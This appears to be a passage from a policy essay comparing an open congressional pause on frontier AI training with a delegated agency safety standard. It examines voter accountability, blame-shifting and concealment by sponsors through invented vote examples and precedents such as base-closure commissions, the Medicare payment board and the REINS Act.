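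An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose that on a scale of strictness most voters want 0, and that presidents who want +3 and −3 win equally often. As before, the loss is the square of the distance between policy and what voters want. If presidents decide alone, the loss is always 9. If career officials who want +4 decide alone, it is 16. But if policy ends up halfway between the president and the officials, it alternates between 3.5 and 0.5, and the average loss is only 6.25. The officials offset one president and reinforce the other, but voters gain more from the first effect than they lose from the second. Under Bill B, a little insulation might similarly stop a halt from starting and ending with each election, while making the president less clearly responsible for it.

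Bressman, in *Beyond Accountability*, thinks the debate has focused too much on elections. She argues that presidential control cannot make agencies legitimate because it overlooks the danger of arbitrary decisions. An agency that approved one AI company's model but refused a similar one from a company the president disliked would be acting arbitrarily, even though it was following an elected official's wishes.

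### Answering for the two bills

Neither bill provides more accountability in every respect.

| | Bill A, the open pause | Bill B, the safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whom voters can remove | Members who voted for the halt, and the president who signed it | Members who created the agency's power, and the president who oversees its use |
| Who must give reasons | Nobody | The agency |
| Who can end the halt early without a vote in Congress | Only a court | The agency, on its own or under a new head, or a court |
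| How long it can last without another vote | Three years | Indefinitely |
| Whether it could end unnoticed | Hardly, since the act fixes the date | Yes, through approvals of individual models |

Mashaw is right that a member who votes for Bill B has cast a recorded vote, but voters learn less from it than from a vote for Bill A. In the earlier example of a 100-member chamber, Bill B passed with 60 votes, 25 of them from members who wanted a test that no developer could pass. A voter who knows only that her representative voted yes should put the chance that she wanted a halt at 42% (25 of 60). If the bill's wording were so agreeable that 95 members voted for it, as with the Clean Air Act, the chance would be 26%, and the voter would learn almost nothing from the vote. Voters would learn much more from a vote for Bill A, because everyone who votes for it wants a halt or is at least willing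 to vote for one. However, Bill A would get only about 25 votes in this chamber, so it would fail and there would be no halt.

The timing also differs. Bill A takes effect at once, so members who pass it in the spring of an election year face voters that November with development already stopped. The agency's rule under Bill B might not appear until the following spring, so members could win re-election on a promise of safe AI before anyone lost a job because of the rule. Some of them would have retired by the next election.

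Bill B would require more public justification for the threshold. Congress could choose 10²⁷ operations because it is a round number, without explaining why it rejected a tenth of that. The agency would have to publish the basis for its rule, reply to comments and defend the rule in court. The benzene case shows that this can be hard. The agency in that case had asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. It lost largely because it had made no proper finding about the danger at 10 parts. If Congress had written 1 part per million into the statute, judges would not have required it to make such a finding.

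The reasons an agency publishes are not always its real ones. Schoenbrod says that when the science on lead was uncertain, the Environmental Protection Agency used "guesstimates" and shaped them to produce a result that politicians would accept. Courts can require a plausible explanation, but they have trouble discovering whether officials reached their conclusion before they found reasons for it. An AI agency would have plenty of room to shape its estimates in the same way, because experts disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe.

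### Whether the halt could end quietly

To relax its rule, the agency would have to repeat the notice-and-comment process, so the change would be at least as public as the original rule. But the people a rule affects may not notice a process that is open to them. The lead rules went through notice and comment repeatedly, and few parents are likely to have followed it.

Approving individual models would draw much less public attention. Bill B doesn't require the agency to publish its finding that a model is safe, or the evidence for it. Officials might accept a slightly weaker argument from one company and then, to be fair, accept the same argument from its competitors. After a few such decisions, the standard would be weaker in practice, even with its text unchanged. Outsiders can't easily see a training run, so the public might not learn that the halt was over until a company released the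 finished model.

A refusal, by contrast, harms a company that has the lawyers and publicity staff to contest it. Companies would complain when the halt began but would have no reason to object when it ended, apart from any whose own applications had failed. Bill B's halt could therefore attract less public attention when it ended than when it began. A duty to publish each approval would fix much of this, though developers would want to keep some of the evidence secret.

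Bill A can also end without a vote, because it lapses after three years. Legislators might welcome that, since none would have to take responsibility for letting development resume. But they would have chosen the expiry date in public, and both sides could campaign over an extension long before then.

### A law that stops nothing

People who want a halt also face the opposite risk, that Congress passes Bill B, its supporters announce that they have made AI safe, and the agency lets development continue. The agency might write a lenient test or approve every applicant. It might also miss its deadline, and then the prohibition would never begin.

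This would suit many legislators. In Case 1 of the earlier calculation, where the agency took most of the blame, a member gained only 200 votes if the standard stopped development. If it stopped nothing and her supporters did not notice, she would gain 4,200 votes from the credit and lose none to blame. In Case 3, where voters easily traced the halt to her, she would gain the same 4,200 instead of losing 4,800. In both cases, after voting for the bill she would have good reason to press the agency privately to go easy on developers. Schoenbrod describes members of Congress doing this over lead. AI safety groups might notice and withdraw their support. That risk was smaller with lead, because few well-funded organisations were monitoring children's exposure.

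A weak standard can do harm. Schoenbrod says the federal lead rule would have overridden stricter limits in New York City and tripled the city's lead emissions. Several AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would also have overridden state laws. If such a bill created a safety standard that an agency barely enforced, legislators could take credit for protecting the public even though it had less protection than before.

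Legislators can also grant an agency a power in a form that is hard to use. Schoenbrod observes that they sometimes do this to settle a dispute over whether the agency should have the power. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days. These short limits might hinder the agency, but they also protect companies from officials who act on weak evidence, so they do not show that the sponsors wanted the power to fail.

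An open pause can also be ineffective, as Mashaw's point about detailed statutes suggests. Developers could stay under Bill A's limit if they learned to build more capable models with fewer operations. Congress could also set the limit so high that nobody planned to reach it. But an expert could compare the limit with companies' plans on the day of the vote and tell reporters that the ban would stop nothing. Nobody could check Bill B this way until the agency had written its test, and perhaps not until it had ruled on several applications.

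### When sponsors hide what they intend

Voters could judge Bill B as a halt if its sponsors said in every interview that no developer could currently pass a strict test, that they wanted the agency to adopt one, and that development should stop until somebody could pass it. But voters still could not vote out the officials who interpreted "safe", and the halt could continue or end without another vote in Congress. Both problems come from delegation itself. Voters may accept them in return for an agency that must explain its decisions and can respond to new evidence.

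Other harms to accountability arise only if the sponsors believe that the bill will stop development but tell the public that responsible companies have nothing to fear. This deception keeps opponents from organising before the vote and leads colleagues who wanted a lenient test to help pass a ban. It also leaves supporters of a halt unable to tell which members to reward. A member who does not know how strict the agency will be is not deceiving anyone, but sponsors who expect it to approve everything deceive worried voters if they tell them that the bill will stop dangerous AI.

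Concealment also undermines the procedures that make delegation defensible. If officials had secretly agreed with the sponsors to refuse everyone, public comments would be pointless and the officials' published reasons would be false. Developers would spend money on applications that could not succeed. The bill might also be worse, since Schoenbrod notes that complicated instructions often serve to "camouflage the buck passing". If the truth came out, voters might suspect every later safety standard of being a disguised ban, including ones that companies could meet.

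The deception might not even produce a lasting halt. In the benzene case, four justices relied partly on the debates in Congress when they concluded that legislators had wanted to prevent significant harm, not to achieve absolute safety. If Bill B's sponsors had assured their colleagues that careful developers would pass, a company challenging a strict reading of the bill could quote them to argue that Congress never meant to stop development.

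## Ways to delegate a hard choice and still vote on it

Congress can leave the details of a painful decision to experts and still make its own members vote on the result. It did so with military bases. Members had spent years protecting bases that most of them agreed the country did not need, until a series of independent commissions got about 120 major ones closed. A similar plan for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, failed.

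### How members kept bases open

In the 1960s the Defense Department closed bases more or less as it liked. *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010) reports that the department announced 954 base changes that decade and carried out all but two. Members of Congress whose districts lost jobs protested, and Congress gradually made closures harder. A 1977 law required the department to notify Congress as soon as it considered closing a major base, and to study the environmental effects before going ahead. Representative Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, said in 1988 that a study could take two years and cost more than $1 million, after which opponents could go to court and demand another. No major base closed between 1977 and 1988.

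The 1977 law halted closures in practice without forbidding them. Brito argues that it let members appear to act in the public interest while protecting their own districts. Congress also blocked closures directly. In an article for the Cato Institute, the political scientist Kenneth Mayer describes a dairy farm that the Navy set up in 1911 after contaminated milk caused a typhoid outbreak at its academy. When the Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law to stop it and kept that law until 1998.

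Each member of Congress had good reason to protect a local military base, because closing it would take jobs from the district while taxpayers everywhere shared the savings. Members also distrusted the Defense Department. When Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, the Defense Secretary offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat.

### A list that nobody could amend

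In 1987 Armey proposed a commission that would recommend military base closures, from which the Defense Secretary could choose. The House rejected it by 197 votes to 192. According to Brito, a major reason was fear that the secretary would pick bases in the districts of the president's opponents. Armey's 1988 version, which required the secretary to accept the whole list or none of it, became law. Some members still complained of partisanship in the choice of bases, and a 1990 law had the president appoint later commissions with the Senate's consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* explains.

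Under the 1990 law, the secretary sent a list to the commission, which held public hearings and could add or remove bases. The president then accepted the commission's list in full or returned it for reconsideration. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless, within 45 days, Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the entire list.

The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) describes how the law made it hard to avoid a vote on a resolution rejecting a list of base closures. A committee lost control of the resolution after 20 days, floor debate lasted two hours at most, and members could not amend it to save a single base. But a president who had just approved the list would probably veto the resolution, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers.

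| Round | Major bases closed | Vote on rejecting the list (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43–381 |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60–364 |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12–83 |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75–343 |
| 2005 | 23 | House, 85–324 |

*Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013), a Defense Department table on the Environmental Protection Agency's website, gives the closure figures for the first four rounds of base realignment and closure (BRAC). *Military Bases* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the 2005 figure.

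No more than 21% of those voting ever chose to reject a base-closure list. Most members had no major base on it, so they could let it stand at little risk to themselves.

### Who took the blame

Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, one of the plan's originators, told a hearing in 1985 how a member of Congress could exploit it. The member would plead for his base and lie down in front of the bulldozers until an aide dragged him away. Voters would then say that he "got whipped, but it was like the Alamo". Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania came close to this. He voted for the 1990 law, then sued when the next closure list included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. He argued the case himself before the Supreme Court and lost, but people at home praised him for trying.

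A shipyard worker who saw only the lawsuit would have thought Specter opposed the closure, although he had voted for the process that produced it. Recorded votes help voters less when a member can support the procedure and then protest its result.

Emrich (2020), in *The electoral effects of closing military bases*, concludes that Congress's fears about closures were probably unfounded. The study examined all the major closures under the commissions and found that they did not affect how House incumbents fared in elections. Voters typically punished the president's party and first-term members instead. But the commissions may also have protected members, and it is hard to tell whether they did because all the closures studied went through commissions. Either way, a president asked to sign a similar law for AI would have reason to worry about the blame.

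Politics had some influence on the commissions. Brito cites a dissertation which found that eight of nine bases that escaped the 1993 list had a senator on one of two defence panels. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because senators from states with large bases tend to seek seats on those panels. *The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) found no evidence of political influence in the 2005 round.

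President Clinton did more damage in 1995. That year's commission voted to close two Air Force maintenance centres, in Texas and California, that each had more than 10,000 civilian jobs. Both states were battlegrounds in the coming presidential election. Clinton could not remove the centres from the list, so he approved the whole list and announced that private contractors would do most of the work at the same sites. Mayer reports that members of Congress were so angry that they refused new rounds of closures in 1997, 1998 and 1999. The all-or-nothing rule kept the list intact but did not control how officials carried it out. A president could weaken Bill B in the same way by appointing more lenient officials.

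According to Brookings' *Speaker McCarthy, we need a BRAC commission*, base-closure commissions succeeded because everyone involved agreed that closing some bases would be good for the country, and only local politics stood in the way. An AI halt meets neither condition, since Congress does not agree that a halt would be good for the country, and the losses from one would reach savers and workers in every district.

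Mayer's example of delegation without such agreement is the Gramm-Rudman law of the 1980s, which imposed automatic spending cuts if Congress missed its deficit targets. When the cuts approached, members postponed the targets, stopped counting some programmes and finally raised the targets.

### A Medicare board with no members

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow the growth of Medicare spending. As *What was the Independent Payment Advisory Board?* explains, the president would have appointed 15 members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the board would have proposed savings whenever spending per person grew faster than a target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*, its proposals would have taken effect automatically unless Congress changed or blocked them in time. If the board proposed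 nothing, the Secretary of Health and Human Services would have had to prepare a proposal.

No president ever appointed a member to the board. Medicare spending grew slowly after 2010, so nothing triggered the board's powers. Congress abolished it in February 2018, after opponents had campaigned against it for years. The American Medical Association was one of those opponents, and its article *Divided Congress not acting on unified appeal for IPAB repeal* mentions a letter to Congress from the association and more than 650 other health care organisations. Representative Phil Gingrey, a Georgia Republican, complained in PBS's *Whether rationing or controlling costs, Medicare board draws heat* that the law gave "a bunch of bureaucrats a stranglehold on Medicare". The House Ways and Means Committee (2015) objected that courts could not review the board's work and that it gave the executive too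 much power.

The base-closing commissions and the Medicare board could both make binding proposals that Congress had to act to stop. A base commission hurt some towns, spared the rest and then disbanded. When Congress passed the law, few towns knew for certain that they would be on the list. The Medicare board, however, was permanent, and doctors and hospitals in every district knew from the start that it might cut their payments, so they could lobby every member of Congress before the board had done anything.

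Leading AI developers would be in the same position under Bill B, because they already know it would stop them. The board never proposed a cut, however, so its history cannot show whether voters would have blamed the board or Congress for one.

### Four ways to redraft Bill B

Mayer points out that delegation and accountability are hard to combine. If Congress can easily revisit an agency's decisions, its members again bear the responsibility they delegated to avoid. The base-closure commissions eased this problem by making revision possible but very difficult.

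Each version of Bill B below adds one clause. The last column assumes that the agency writes a test that no developer can meet.

| Version | Clause added to Bill B | If Congress then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval vote | The Agency's rule takes effect after 45 days unless Congress enacts a resolution rejecting it. | The halt begins |
| Approval vote | The Agency's rule has no effect until Congress enacts a resolution approving it. | The halt never begins |
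| Expiry | The prohibition ends three years after the rule takes effect, unless Congress renews it. | The halt begins, then lapses |
| Statement of effect | Congress expects that no developer can yet meet the rule, and that training above the limit will stop until one can. | The halt begins and has no end date |

Case 1 of the earlier calculation shows how many votes the clauses would lose a legislator. With an open pause, she would gain 6,000 votes from credit and lose 10,000 from blame. Under the original Bill B, she keeps 70% of the credit and 40% of the blame, for a net gain of 200 votes.

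### A vote to reject the rule

The disapproval clause copies the base-closure law. Voters would learn where members stood on an actual test. The president would also have to take a side by signing or vetoing any rejection. If the president vetoed it, 146 of the 435 House members could keep the halt in place by voting against an override.

The vote would be riskier for members than a vote on bases, because few could treat the losses as another district's problem. If voting to keep the rule raised the Case 1 legislator's share of the blame from 40% to 60%, she would lose a net 1,800 votes, so she would prefer to vote for rejection and hope that a veto saved the rule. Like Specter, she could support the process and protest the outcome. The halt could survive such votes if the president wanted it, but a president who opposed it would sign the rejection, and simple majorities would be enough to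 end the halt.

### A vote to approve the rule

Many Republicans support the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, which would require Congress to approve all major rules before they take effect. According to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*, it would cover rules with an annual financial impact of at least $100 million. A rule halting frontier AI would easily exceed that threshold. Members have introduced versions in every Congress since 2009, and the House has passed several, but the Senate has passed none, according to Ballotpedia News' *House Judiciary's budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*. Supporters failed to get it into the 2025 budget law, and E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* rated its chances of winning 60 Senate votes as slim. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objects that the act would replace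 scientific judgement with politics in deciding rules.

An approval vote would best answer the complaint that officials, rather than elected representatives, make the hard choice. Members would have to support a particular test after seeing the agency's reasons. But approving a test that nobody can pass is as open as voting for Bill A, so the Case 1 legislator would lose 4,000 votes by doing it. According to the blame account, a halt would then pass only if an open pause would pass too.

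The vote would still come later than a vote on Bill A, after the agency had investigated. If the agency's findings alarmed voters enough to raise the credit from 6,000 votes to 11,000, she would gain by approving the rule.

The original bill might lose few votes if it included the clause. In the earlier chamber of 100, the 35 members who wanted a test that careful developers could pass and the 25 who wanted an impossible one could still enact the bill together. But only the 25 would vote to approve an impossible test. An agency that foresaw this would probably write the milder test, and the law would not halt AI development.

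Congress could also block the standard without voting against it, because under this clause a rule can't take effect without a floor vote. The clause could set a deadline for that vote, as the base-closure law did, but either chamber can set such a procedure aside. The House did so in 1989, when it delayed a vote on the first list of bases, and changed the procedure again in 2005.

Congressional inaction could end a halt too. If a court struck down a rule that Congress had approved, developers could resume training until Congress approved the agency's replacement. Inaction could also prolong a halt, because the strict rule would stay in force until Congress approved a more lenient one. A 2024 version of the REINS Act proposed exemptions for deregulatory actions. If Bill B had a similar exemption, Congress would have to vote to start a halt, but the agency might be able to end it alone.

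### A halt that expires

An expiry date would keep Bill B's halt from lasting for decades, as California's nuclear halt has. It could also make Bill B easier to pass, because a temporary halt does less harm. If the time limit cut the blame in Case 1 from 10,000 votes to 7,000 and left the credit unchanged, supporting the bill would gain the legislator 1,400 votes instead of 200.

Renewal would be harder because members would have to vote openly to continue a halt whose drawbacks people had already felt. With the same credit and blame, a member would lose 1,000 votes by renewing the halt, so she would prefer to let it lapse. She would not need to vote against it, and supporters might struggle to identify who had ended it.

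The power to close military bases lapsed this way, most recently in 2006. Congress declined six consecutive annual requests for a new round of closures, the last in 2017, according to *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025). Bases that had already closed stayed closed after the power expired, but an AI halt would end on its expiry date, so advocates would have to win the argument again every three years. Requiring each chamber to vote on renewal would at least put members on record, though a chamber could waive the deadline for that vote.

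### Saying that the standard will stop development

The last clause makes members state the bill's expected effect before they vote, without changing what developers must do. It is aimed at sponsors who want a halt but promise that careful companies will meet the standard. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a hybrid of the two approaches, goes further by ordering a pause in its text.

The clause would make a vote for Bill B almost as easy to trace as a vote for Bill A. If the legislator kept 90% of the credit and the blame, she would lose a net 3,600 votes. The bill would also lose the 35 members who wanted a test that developers could pass, leaving it with 25 supporters in that chamber of 100.

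Delegation might still protect a legislator from some blame if voters reacted like Hill's readers, who blamed a legislature less even when its agency had no power over the outcome. But the legislator would benefit only if delegation reduced blame more than credit, and Hill's result does not show that it would.

The clause is least risky for legislators when the effect they must state is popular. If Congress had been required in 1977 to state that it expected no major base to close, it might well have passed the law anyway, since nearly every member had a base to protect or colleagues who did. For an AI halt, the statement would also help the agency in legal disputes. If a company quoted members' speeches to challenge a strict test, the agency could cite the statute itself to show that Congress had expected development to stop.
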